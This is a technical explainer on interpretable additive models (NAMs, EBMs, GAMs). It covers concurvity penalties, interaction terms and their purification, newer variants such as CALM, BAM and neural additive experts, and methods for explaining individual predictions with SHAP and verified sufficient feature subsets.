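Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant c and functions g1 to gp, not all zero, such that

c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + ... + gp(xp) = 0

for every case in the data. A modeller can add any multiple of these functions to a NAM's curves without changing its predictions. In the example, g1 is x1 and g2 is −x2, and adding seven times these functions turns (3x, 0) into (10x, −7x). In real data the sum is usually only close to zero, so the alternative curves fit slightly differently, but the difference can be too small to detect.

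Ordinary correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, while concurvity also covers curved relationships and relationships among several features. Siems and colleagues give the example of a feature x1 drawn from a normal distribution and a feature x2 equal to its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but a feature network can compute |x1| from x1 and so reproduce x2 exactly. With three features, an example is systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure. Pulse pressure is systolic minus diastolic pressure, so any one of the three can be calculated from the other two, even if no two of them are perfectly correlated.

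Siems and colleagues write that linear dependence and concurvity do not imply each other in general. For a NAM, though, an exact linear relationship among the features always creates concurvity, because the model's curves can be straight lines.

### The penalty and its cost

To reduce concurvity, Siems and colleagues add λR to the training loss, where

R = [2 / (p(p − 1))] × sum over all pairs i < j of |corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))|

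R is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of two features, over all pairs. If the correlations between three features' contributions are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1, R is 0.4. Siems and colleagues prove that concurvity is impossible when all the contributions are uncorrelated with one another. Computing R typically takes less than 10% as long as a forward pass of the NAM.

Because R is an average, it can be low even when there is a serious problem. With 39 features, one perfectly correlated pair raises R by only about 0.001. A modeller should therefore also check the largest correlation.

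Siems and colleagues first tested the penalty on artificial data in which the outcome equals x1, and x2 has no effect of its own. They trained 40 models for each setting.

- When the features were independent, the NAM found the right curves with or without the penalty.
- When the features were identical, the NAM used both without the penalty and mostly one with it, and which one it used was arbitrary.
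- When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the penalized NAM usually chose x1, the correct one.

In the absolute-value example, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy.

The penalty reduced accuracy more on California Housing. It cut R from about 0.2 to 0.05, but the average test error over 60 runs rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, or by about $6,000. That increase is more than a third of the NAM's advantage over linear regression in the 2021 results, so it is hard to agree with Siems and colleagues that the penalty maintains high accuracy here. The curves did become easier to read. The contributions of population and number of households had largely cancelled each other out, but the penalty made both small and hardly changed the curve for median income.

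The penalty doesn't always settle which of two correlated features gets the effect. Across runs of the penalized housing models, the importance of latitude and longitude fell into two clusters, and so did the importance of bedrooms and households. Siems and colleagues interpret this as the penalty selecting one feature from each pair. Someone who trained only one model would see a clear choice and not know that another seed might reverse it.

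### Several right answers

Zhang and colleagues show that even a clean set of curves can be one of several that fit the data about equally well. They use artificial data with seven features, in which the outcome depends directly on only x1, x5 and x6, and x5 is the square of x3 plus a little noise. A NAM with the three correct features had a test error of 0.528. Replacing x5 with x3 gave 0.539, a difference of about one standard deviation across runs. A modeller who didn't know how the data were made would have little reason to prefer x5 to x3.

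They also tested the penalty on two features with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that includes the smaller of the two values. As the penalty increased, the contributions became less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way. This can happen because correlation measures only linear relationships. For example, if x is symmetric around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x². Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing a measure that can also detect nonlinear dependence, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.

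They argue that the right response depends on the model's purpose. One reproducible set of curves may be enough for automated decisions. When the goal is to learn about the data, they recommend letting domain experts choose from a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy, called a Rashomon set.

Outside knowledge can also constrain the curves during training. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained an additive model to classify the gender of people in photographs from attributes such as lipstick and beards. It learned curves that contradicted common sense. Accuracy stayed about the same when they required the curves to run in the expected direction, so the data alone had not determined even the direction of these curves.

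### Different algorithms on the same data

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting GAMs on ten datasets, but did not include NAMs. Four of the best were the EBM, boosted one-split trees, splines and FLAM, a method that favours flat curves with occasional jumps. Their average AUCs were between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves sometimes showed different patterns.

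On the COMPAS data, splines and FLAM showed a clear effect of race, but an EBM variant that builds each new tree on whichever feature helps most showed almost none. Splines also showed risk rising strongly with length of stay, while FLAM showed no effect. The AUCs of these three models were between 0.742 and 0.745, too close to decide between them. Chang and colleagues warn that a model using few features can hide a bias, because it may capture the effect of race through correlated features.

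Some disagreements come from the shapes each algorithm tends to fit rather than from concurvity. In MIMIC-II, the EBM and FLAM captured the drop in the oxygen curve at 332, but splines smoothed it away and distorted the curve between 300 and 600. Only the tree-based models captured the dips in the blood-pressure curve at 175, 200 and 225.

To test which algorithms recover the true curves, Chang and colleagues kept the real features but generated new outcomes from a known GAM. Each algorithm did best when its own kind of model had generated the outcomes. When the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so the dips in these models' curves for the real data are weaker evidence of treatment thresholds than they seem. Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, one of the EBM's developers, still recommend tree-based GAMs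 overall.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) found much more agreement on California Housing. A NAM, backfitting, a network shared between features and an ensemble of one-split trees learned similar curves wherever data was plentiful, even for latitude and longitude. The curves differed mainly at extreme values.

The choice of features may partly explain the contrast with the unstable housing curves of Siems and colleagues. Siems and colleagues used totals, such as the numbers of bedrooms and households, which all tend to grow with the size of a district. Di Cecco used averages, such as rooms per household, which do not. A modeller can sometimes reduce concurvity by redefining the features.

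Di Cecco infers that if two methods disagree where data are dense, at least one has not finished training. This inference holds only if the data determine the curves. When two features are identical, fully trained models can disagree about their curves everywhere. Di Cecco acknowledges this problem for average rooms and average bedrooms, whose correlation is above 0.8. The data determine the combined contribution of these two features well, but not their individual curves. The methods may agree on those curves partly because they are all biased towards smooth ones.

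### Moving effects between curves and interaction terms

Adding an interaction term creates another ambiguity, even if the features are independent. Park and colleagues give this example:

x1 + x2 + x1x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2)

Both sides of the equation are the same function, but the curve for x1 rises in the left-hand version and falls in the right-hand one. The right-hand version moves 2x1 from that curve into the interaction term.

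The usual solution is the functional ANOVA rule, which puts as much of the effect as possible into single-feature curves. It requires the interaction term to average zero over x1 at every fixed value of x2, and over x2 at every fixed value of x1. If w(x1, x2) is the weight given to each combination of values, the first condition is

sum over x1 of w(x1, x2) × f12(x1, x2) = 0, for every x2

and the other condition swaps x1 and x2. The single-feature curves must also average zero, as in ordinary centring.

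Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give an algorithm for applying the rule to an interaction stored as a table. It subtracts each row's weighted average from the row and adds it to the curve for the row's feature, then does the same with the columns. It repeats these steps until every average is zero, without changing the model's predictions. For a pair network in a NAM, the modeller would first evaluate the network on a grid, so the result would be approximate.

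For example, suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds only for patients with both diabetes and kidney disease. The table of values is

| | No kidney disease | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 |

If all four combinations have equal weight, the row averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtracting them changes the lower row to −0.5 and 0.5. The column averages are then −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting them leaves 0.25 and −0.25 in the upper row and −0.25 and 0.25 in the lower. After centring, the curve for diabetes is −0.25 without the disease and +0.25 with it, and the bias rises by 0.25.

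The result depends on the weights. If only 10% of patients have each disease, independently of the other, the same steps give much smaller single-feature effects.

| Assumed patients | Added to the bias | Diabetes curve, without and with | Interaction if both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% have each disease | 0.25 | −0.25 and +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10% have each disease | 0.01 | −0.01 and +0.09 | +0.81 |

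A patient with both diseases gets a total of 1 in either version. But the apparent effect of diabetes is 0.5 in one version and 0.1 in the other, because it equals the share of patients who have kidney disease. Two hospitals with the same model could therefore publish different curves for diabetes.

Researchers choose the weights in different ways. Lengerich and colleagues compare uniform weights, the observed frequencies of combinations, and a mixture of the two. *SCAN* (2026), which presents a neural additive network with interactions, applies the rule after training and uses each feature's observed distribution as if the features were independent. This gives weight to combinations that may never occur, such as a latitude and longitude that fall in the ocean. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that the split depends on the chosen distribution.

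The choice matters on real data. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm corrected this error. In their MIMIC-III models, the assumed distribution affected the shape of the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, near a value of 50.

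The functional ANOVA rule fixes one way of writing a given function, but it doesn't remove concurvity. For example, 3x1 and 1.5x1 + 1.5x2 are different functions that agree only where x1 equals x2. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, the data can't show which function is right.

### A checking procedure

A modeller can check a fitted NAM as follows:

1. Measure concurvity. Compute the correlation between the contributions of every pair of features and look at the largest values as well as R. Then, for each feature, fit an additive model that predicts its contribution from all the other features. If this model explains 95% of the variation on held-out cases, the other features can largely imitate the curve, even if no single pair is highly correlated.
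2. Refit the NAM about ten times with different seeds and training samples, and also vary the penalties, since a penalty can make every run choose the same split.
3. Fit at least two other kinds of GAM, such as an EBM and a spline model. Keep the models whose test losses are about as good as the NAM's.
4. Centre all the curves on the same cases. If the models have interaction terms, apply the functional ANOVA rule to all of them with the same weights.
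5. Compare the curves where data are dense, looking for changes in direction and for jumps that only some models show.

One way to summarize the comparison is with Park and colleagues' stability score. For each case, it divides the curves' summed squared deviations from their average by their summed squared contributions, then averages the results over cases. If five of ten curves are at 0.4 for some feature value and five are at 0.6, the score there is 0.04. If five are at 0.3 and five at −0.1, it is 0.8. Across nine datasets, Park and colleagues report scores of 0.013 to 0.076 for NAMs and 0.008 to 0.035 for their own model. The score can be high where curves cross zero, even if they differ only trivially, so the modeller should also report the spread in log-odds or dollars.

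When the curves differ between models, the report should show all the versions. If models divide an effect between two features differently, the features' combined contribution is often stable. In the duplicated-measurement example, it is 3x in every model, and the modeller can report this total with a warning that it holds only while the two columns match. For COMPAS, the modeller would report that equally accurate models have different curves for race, and would not present one model's flat curve as evidence of no bias.

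## Deciding whether to add feature interactions

Suppose either of two drugs cures a disease, but they cancel each other out in a patient who takes both. The table shows this pattern, called exclusive-or, with 1 for patients who recover and 0 for those who do not.

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 0 | 1 |
| With drug A | 1 | 0 |

No sum of single-feature functions can reproduce this table. An additive model predicts b + fA + fB for each cell, so its predictions must have the same total on both diagonals, because each total contains b twice and every value of fA and fB once. In the table, the diagonals add up to 0 and 2. If the four groups are equally large and the loss is squared error, the best additive model predicts 0.5 for everyone and both of its curves are flat.

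An additive model gives drug A the same effect with or without drug B, and an interaction is any departure from this. For two values of each feature, its size is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

which is −2 here and 0 in any additive model. With a logit link, this comparison applies to log-odds rather than probabilities.

Real interactions are usually less extreme. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses hourly records of bicycle rentals. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A model with a single curve for the hour has to average the two patterns. On these data, an EBM restricted to single-feature curves has an RMSE of 100 rentals, and allowing ten feature pairs reduces it to 55.

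### Terms for pairs

A model with pair terms adds functions of two features, such as f12(x1, x2) and f13(x1, x3), to the sum of single-feature curves. In a NAM, each pair function is a network with two inputs. The plot of a pair function is a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution at each pair of values. The table of drugs is in effect a heat map with four cells.

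A useful test for any model with interactions is whether a reader can predict the effect of changing one feature without knowing the values of the others. A plain NAM passes because the effect is the difference between two points on one curve. With pair terms, the reader must also add a difference from every heat map that includes the feature, and those differences depend on the other features' values.

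In the bicycle model, the hour appears in seven heat maps. Moving the hour from 8 am to 10 am on a working day changes the EBM's prediction by −430 to −257 rentals for the middle 90% of rows. On days off, the range is +54 to +215. The functional ANOVA rule would make the hour's own curve show an average effect, but it wouldn't narrow these ranges. A feature that appears in no pair still passes the test.

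### How much accuracy pairs add

Radenovic and colleagues trained NAMs and NBMs with every possible pair of features on datasets with few enough features to allow it. They used the same measures as in their comparison without pairs, so a lower score is better only on California Housing.

| Dataset | NAM | NAM with pairs | NBM with pairs | XGBoost | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
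| California Housing | 0.572 | 0.492 | 0.478 | 0.443 | 0.501 |
| CoverType | 0.736 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.969 |
| iNaturalist Birds | 0.419 | 0.459 | 0.468 | – | 0.458 |
| FICO | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.793 | 0.794 |

On California Housing, adding feature pairs reduces the NAM's error by about $8,000, which is 62% of the gap between its error and XGBoost's. On CoverType, adding pairs reduces the share of wrong predictions from 26% to 11%.

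Adding feature pairs doesn't help on FICO, and the NBM's score drops slightly, from 0.805 to 0.803. The bicycle study also found almost no difference when it tested EBMs on the same 10,459 credit applications. Accuracy was 72.8% without pairs and 72.9% with them. Neither of the black-box models in the table beats the plain NAM on FICO, so pairs had little room to improve the results.

A quick check before adding any pairs is to train a black box and compare it with the additive model on validation cases. If the black box does no better, the additive model is the one to keep. Trying more than one kind of black box is safer. On CoverType, XGBoost's results alone would have led us to think that pairs capture everything, but the unrestricted network showed that much better performance was possible. If the models tie, interactions may still exist, but the black boxes couldn't use them to improve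 predictions with the data available.

### Choosing the pairs

Including every pair is rarely practical with many features. In their 2013 paper, Lou, Caruana and colleagues fit the single-feature curves first and then rank the pairs by how much each one reduces the remaining error. In the drug example, the additive model leaves errors of −0.5 and +0.5 in alternate cells, and a function of both drugs removes them all. A function of drug A and an unrelated feature, such as the patient's birthday, would remove nothing, because the errors average zero for every combination of their values.

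The modeller still has to decide how many of the top pairs to keep. A comparison of two studies shows that the lower-ranked pairs can add little accuracy. On California Housing, which has 28 possible pairs, adding 8 pairs reduced the error of the EBM in the bicycle study from 0.55 to 0.47. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, allowed up to five pairs per feature, which is enough for all 28, and reduced the error from 0.55 to 0.462.

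Hierarchy constraints shorten the search by excluding pairs based on which features have selected curves. GAMI-Net, a neural additive model with pairwise interactions, considers a pair only if at least one of the two features already has a selected curve. If 10 of 100 features have selected curves, 945 of the 4,950 pairs remain. A stricter rule requires both features to have selected curves, which leaves 45 pairs.

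These rules can discard a real interaction. In the exclusive-or example, both drugs have flat curves, so either rule could exclude the only pair that matters. The bicycle study includes a milder case, using artificial data whose outcome contains log|x2| × sin(πx3/2). The curve for x2 is nearly flat because its effect cancels out across values of x3, while x3 has a clear effect of its own. The stricter rule would probably reject this pair, although adding pair terms raises the share of variance explained from 53% to 97%.

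A third approach learns which terms to keep during training. GRAND-SLAMIN, which Ibrahim and colleagues proposed in 2023, builds its functions from soft decision trees, whose branches blend into each other instead of switching abruptly. Each candidate term has a gate that can remove it, and training adjusts the gates along with the trees. The modeller can add hierarchy constraints. In Koike's tests, GRAND-SLAMIN had an error of 0.564 on California Housing, much worse than the EBM's 0.462. But Koike used fixed settings instead of the usual search for good ones, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

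Learned selection can also produce a long list of pairs. NODE-GA2M, another tree-based model that learns its pairs through backpropagation, used an average of 89 pairs on the 14 regression datasets in the bicycle study. The EBM used 14 and was usually at least as accurate.

### Triples and larger groups

Functions of three features can capture interactions that functions of two miss. On CoverType, Radenovic and colleagues' NBM reaches 96.3% accuracy with triples, compared with 89.1% with pairs and 96.9% for the unrestricted network.

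One argument against adding three-feature interactions is that they are too hard to visualize to count as interpretable. CoverType's 54 features form 24,804 triples, and each feature appears in 1,378 of them as well as in 53 pairs. To predict the effect of changing one feature, a reader would need the values of all the other features and a computer, as with a black box.

Sparse interaction additive networks, which Enouen and Liu introduced in 2022, limit the number of interaction terms by including only groups of features that an initial search finds to interact. If the search finds only a few triples, a modeller could draw each one as a row of heat maps, one for each range of the third feature. To work out one feature's effect, the reader would still need the values of the other two features in every triple that includes it.

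### Several predictors per feature

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each feature several predictors, called experts. The other features influence how much weight each expert gets, and the model adds no terms for pairs of features.

For each feature, a network converts the value into a list of numbers, and four experts each turn that list into a possible contribution. A gate scores the four experts using the lists from all the features, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the prediction is the sum of all the features' contributions and a constant. If two experts give +2 and −1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a contribution of 1.7, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 produce −0.4.

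Two experts are enough for the drug example. For drug A, one expert outputs 0 without the drug and 1 with it, and the other outputs 1 without it and 0 with it. The gate gives almost all the weight to the first expert for patients who don't take drug B and to the second for those who do. Drug B affects the prediction only through the gate. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with enough experts, such a model can approximate any continuous model with pair terms as closely as desired.

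The plot for each feature shows a band between its lowest and highest expert, with dots for the contributions in actual cases. For longitude in California, the band is wide between 120°W and 119°W, and most of the dots lie near its lower edge. A plot of longitude with latitude shows that the coast raises prices at those longitudes, while other areas may lower them.

A penalty on the differences between a feature's experts controls the width of the bands. Xiong and colleagues measure the effect with an additivity score, roughly the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that comes from its own value, averaged over the features. These are their results for California Housing.

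| Penalty | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

They recommend starting with a penalty of 0.1, where the error is close to XGBoost's 0.443 and lower than that of any pair model they tested. But at that setting, 44% of the variation in a typical feature's contribution comes from the other features. A penalty of 10 loses about half of the gain over a plain NAM but makes the bands much narrower.

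The bands also leave out part of the effect of changing a feature. In the drug example, drug B's plot is a flat line with a band of zero width. Yet giving drug B to a patient who already takes drug A changes the prediction from 1 to 0, because it changes the gate for drug A. Xiong and colleagues correctly say that the bands hold for any input, but each band bounds only its own feature's contribution. Changing a feature can also change the other features' contributions, so the model fails the test unless the penalty is high enough to make it additive.

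### One curve for each situation

The bicycle study proposes conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which replace the gate with rules that a person can read. A feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on the other features determine which one applies. Training has four steps:

1. Train a black box, by default XGBoost.
2. Take one case, vary a single feature, and record how the black box's output changes. Repeat this for many cases to get one curve per case. If the curves are parallel, the feature has no interactions. For the half of the features whose curves differ most, grow a small decision tree that uses the other features to sort the cases into groups with similar curves.
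3. Keep a tree only if it helps an additive model imitate the black box, by at least one percentage point of the variance. An interaction between the hour and the type of day shows up in both features' curves, so this step usually discards one of the two trees.
4. Fit one curve per group to the recorded outcomes by boosting, with each curve learning only from the cases in its group.

With one split per feature, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, it contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am changes the prediction by −353 on a working day and +134 on a day off. These numbers are exact for every row, while the EBM with pairs could give only the ranges above.

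Changing a feature can also switch another feature's curve. In this model, temperature and year have different curves before and after 6:30 am, so moving the hour from 5 am to 8 am adds between 36 and 334 more rentals than the hour's own curve shows. A dotted line on the hour's plot marks 6:30 am, and an arrow shows the direction of the jump. In the drug example, a CALM that gives drug A two curves would put such a line on drug B's flat plot, so the reader would at least know that drug B matters.

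A CALM therefore comes close to passing the test. The reader needs to know which condition applies, and the answer is exact if the change crosses no dotted line. More splits make this harder, since each extra level can double the number of curves.

The study describes CALM's accuracy as broadly comparable to that of models with pairs, which is generous. CALM was better than the EBM with pairs on 1 of 24 datasets, level on 12 and worse on 11. It was better than the EBM without pairs on 11 datasets and worse on none. The study counts two models as level if their scores differ by no more than the larger of their standard deviations across the five test parts.

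CALM could use up to two levels of splits in these results, so its bicycle model, with an RMSE of 62, is more complicated than the two-curve version above. On California Housing, CALM's error is 0.52, between the EBM's 0.55 without pairs and 0.47 with them. CALM may do worse than the EBM with pairs partly because a few thresholds on latitude can only roughly describe how the effect of longitude changes along a coast.

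CALM does better when a condition involves several features. In one artificial dataset, where the signs of x1 and x2 together determine the curve for x3, CALM explains 99% of the variance, while the EBM explains 71% with pairwise interactions and 48% without them.

The rules are moderately stable. When the study refitted CALM on five overlapping portions of each dataset, 71% of features got the same tree structure every time. That figure includes features that never got a tree, so agreement on the actual splits may be lower.

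### Sums of simple hills

Koike objects that heat maps are hard to read even one at a time, because EBMs and similar models learn irregular contours with sharp local changes. Bivariate additive models (BAMs) therefore have no free-form functions at all. Each term is a single smooth hill or valley over two features:

f(x1, x2) = a × e^(−d²/2)

Here a is the hill's height, which is negative for a valley, and d is the distance from its centre, measured in units of the hill's width. The width can differ in four directions, and the hill can be tilted. Eight numbers describe each hill, so a model with 15 hills needs only 121 numbers, including the constant, plus the choice of features.

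Training also determines which features each hill uses. At first, each of a hill's two inputs is a weighted average of all the features. A function called entmax sets the smallest weights to exactly zero, and lowering a temperature setting gradually concentrates the rest on one feature. Training then fixes that choice and refines the hills. If both inputs end up as the same feature, the term becomes a single-feature curve. The outcome depends on the random start, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training loss.

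Koike's example model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from three terms. The first is highest for women in first class, the second is lowest for adults in third class, and the third is highest for women without siblings or a spouse on board. For one passenger, the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, and the constant is −0.010. They add up to −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival, almost entirely because of the second term.

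With 15 terms, BAM's error on bicycle rentals is 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM with pairs. On Titanic, BAM and both EBMs perform about equally well. On the other four datasets, BAM does worse than even the EBM without pairs. On California Housing, for example, its error is 0.589, compared with 0.550. Simple hills seem to work when a few strong interactions dominate, but they lose detail that ordinary curves would capture.

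A reader needs to know the partner feature's value in every term that includes a given feature to predict how much changing that feature will change a BAM's output. With 15 terms and 8 features, each feature appears in about four terms on average. But the simple shape helps the reader predict direction. If a hill isn't tilted, the partner's value changes the size of the effect but never reverses it, so the reader can tell from the plot whether that term will rise or fall.

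### Weighing accuracy against readability

The table compares each model's error on California Housing with the error of an EBM without pairs in the same study, because the studies split the data differently.

| Model | Error relative to the EBM | What a reader needs to know to predict the effect of changing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | +2% | Nothing else |
| CALM | −5% | Which curves apply, and the size of any marked jump |
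| BAM, 15 terms | +7% | The partner in each term, about four on average |
| EBM, 8 pairs | −15% | The partner in each pair, two on average |
| NAM, all 28 pairs | −12% | All seven other features |
| Neural additive experts | −19% | All seven other features |

For housing, a short list of ranked pairs looks like the best compromise. It gets most of the available accuracy, and a reader looking for one feature's effect has to look up about two others. CALM would be better where the interactions follow clear conditions, such as working days and days off, particularly if people will often ask what happens when one feature changes.

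A modeller can also allow interactions among only some of the features. For example, if a hospital wants to read the effect of a drug's dose from one curve, the modeller can leave the dose out of every pair. The curve will then show exactly how the dose affects the model's prediction. But if the dose acts differently in patients with kidney disease, the curve will blend the two effects, so the modeller should first check how much accuracy the model loses without the dose's pairs.

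## Explaining a single prediction

A loan applicant usually wants the reasons for one decision, not the shape of every curve in the model. If the model has no interaction terms, the simplest way to explain a prediction is to list each feature's contribution to it.

Suppose a bank uses a NAM to predict whether applicants will repay, and lends if the log-odds of repayment are zero or higher. The numbers in this example are invented. The bias is −0.4, and one applicant's payment history contributes +1.5, income +0.6, existing debts −0.3, years in the current job +0.2 and recent credit applications −0.1. These add up to log-odds of +1.5, which correspond to an 82% probability of repayment, so the bank lends.

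If the model has dozens of features, the bank could list the bias and the largest contributions and combine the rest into one entry, here "everything else, −0.2", so that the numbers still add up.

If the curves are centred, each number compares the applicant with the average of the training data. A different comparison group would give different numbers. For example, if payment history contributes +1.0 on average among people who got loans, this applicant is only 0.5 above that average. When features depend on one another, the model may also split an effect arbitrarily between their curves, and the numbers in the list reflect that split.

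### Contributions and SHAP values

For a purely additive model, SHAP produces the same list, provided that it varies the features independently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out the usual definition. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary at random. With d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

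Φj = sum over all S without j of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The weights add up to 1. They average the effect of revealing feature j over every order in which one could reveal the features. In an additive model,

v(S) = b + (contributions of the features in S) + (average contributions of the others)

Revealing feature j therefore replaces its average contribution with its actual one and changes nothing else. The difference is the same for every S, so

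Φj = fj(xj) − average of fj

If the curves are centred, each has an average of zero, so a feature's SHAP value equals its contribution. If the income curve averaged 0.2 and income contributed 0.6 to the prediction, its SHAP value would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Common SHAP software estimates these values by sampling sets of features, which is unnecessary for a NAM because they can be calculated directly from the curves.

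SHAP values depend on the choice of v, as *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) points out. Observational SHAP, for example, lets the unknown features vary only in ways that fit the known ones. If a model outputs 3x1, and in the data x2 always equals x1 and both average zero, then knowing either feature reveals the output. Observational SHAP therefore gives each feature 1.5x1, although the curve for x2 is flat.

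The equality also holds only on the scale where the model adds its contributions, such as log-odds, so SHAP values for probabilities are not points on the curves.

### The shortest list that guarantees the outcome

Unlike a contribution list, a sufficient subset shows which of the applicant's features were enough to secure the loan. It is a set of features whose values fix the predicted class whatever values the other features take within a stated range. To find one, the bank needs the lowest point of each feature's curve in that range.

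| Feature | Contribution | Lowest possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | +1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Income | +0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Existing debts | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Years in job | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Recent applications | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

If all five features can vary, the total can fall to −3.1. Fixing a feature at the applicant's value raises this worst case by the feature's gap, which is its contribution minus its minimum. Fixing payment history alone raises it to −0.6, and fixing income alone raises it to −1.7, so neither is enough. Fixing both raises it by 3.9, to +0.8. The bank can therefore tell the applicant that payment history and income guaranteed the loan.

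Adding features from the largest gap to the smallest, and stopping as soon as the set is enough, always finds the smallest set. No k features can raise the worst case by more than the k with the largest gaps, so if those k are not enough, no other k features are.

Sorting features by the size of their contributions could fail. If years in the job contributed 0 but could fall to −3, it would come last despite having the largest gap between its current and lowest possible contributions. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a model trained on the FICO credit data. Small changes in either of two features could reverse a positive prediction, although the model's curves might suggest that a third feature alone secured it.

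The usual method for ordinary neural networks is a greedy one that goes through the features in some order and frees each one if the class is still certain. In the table's order, it keeps payment history, frees income, keeps debts and years in the job, and frees recent applications. The worst case is then exactly zero, which still counts as a yes. None of the three remaining features can be freed, but the list is longer than necessary.

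The gaps also show which changes could have reversed the decision. The total is 1.5 above the threshold, so a change in payment history alone could have led to a rejection, but a change in income alone could not have.

The answer also depends on the threshold. If the bank lent at a probability of 20%, or log-odds of about −1.4, payment history alone would be sufficient. For a refused applicant, the method uses the highest point of each curve instead of the lowest. With several classes, it can compare the predicted class with one other class at a time, using the differences between their curves.

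### Finding the minimum of a feature network

These calculations are simple arithmetic once the minima are known. Proving how low each feature network's output can go is harder, because a sample of points might miss a narrow dip. Bassan and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays above a given level for every input in a range.

Their algorithm has two stages. The first narrows the range containing each curve's minimum by repeated halving. Suppose the verifier's initial bounds put the income curve between −1.2 and +0.9. The algorithm checks whether the curve always stays above the midpoint, −0.15. It does not, so the minimum is between −1.2 and −0.15. Two more checks, at about −0.68 and −0.94, narrow this to between −0.94 and −0.68, which puts the gap between 1.28 and 1.54. That is precise enough to rank income below payment history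 and above the other three features, so the algorithm can stop. It handles the networks in parallel and continues until no two features' ranges overlap.

The second stage finds how many of the top features to fix. Fixing more features never undoes a guarantee, so the algorithm can use binary search. With 23 features, it might test the top 12, then the top 6 or 18, and so on.

| Method, with 23 features | Checks of the whole model | Result |
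|---|---|---|
| Try every subset | Up to 8.4 million | Smallest sufficient subset |
| Greedy deletion | 23 | No feature can be removed, but a smaller set may exist |
| Sort, then binary search | About 5 | Smallest sufficient subset |

Bassan and colleagues describe the number of queries as logarithmic in the number of features, but this covers only the second stage. The first stage also needs queries for every feature, often about three each, which makes about 69 for 23 features. These queries run on much smaller networks and, with enough processors, can run at the same time. If two gaps are almost equal, separating them takes more queries, but even in the worst case the total grows only linearly with the number of bits needed to store the model.

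### Measured sizes and times

Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with greedy deletion on three datasets, using the standard 64-64-32 feature networks. One greedy version took the features in their listed order, and the other ordered them by how sensitive the prediction was to each. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute one.

| Dataset | Features | Sort and search | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
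|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 20 | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| FICO | 23 | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The new algorithm's explanations are much shorter than those from greedy deletion in the listed order, but on Credit, greedy deletion in order of sensitivity gives explanations that are almost as short. The new algorithm is also slower than both greedy versions on FICO, although the paper claims substantial speed gains in general. Many greedy runs on Breast Cancer probably reached the 600-second time limit before they had finished shortening their explanations.

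The size of an explanation depends heavily on how far the other features may move. On FICO, explanations averaged 2.8 features when each rescaled input could move by 0.1 in either direction, and 5.6 when it could move by 0.5. The table uses 0.5 for FICO and Credit but only 0.01 for Breast Cancer. At 0.5, the Breast Cancer explanations averaged 9.8 features. The averages leave out trivial cases, such as those where the explanation included every feature.

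Bassan and colleagues then replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced sample points. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but the verifier confirmed 31% of the resulting explanations on Credit and 25% on FICO. The researchers attribute the failures to peaks and dips that fell between the sample points.

Such a high failure rate would be surprising if each check covered a single curve. With 1,000 evenly spaced samples over a range of width 1, every value is within about 0.0005 of a sample, so a curve with a slope of at most 20 could dip only 0.01 below its lowest sample. The failures may instead come from checks of the whole model, where 1,000 samples are too few to cover the combinations of 20 features.

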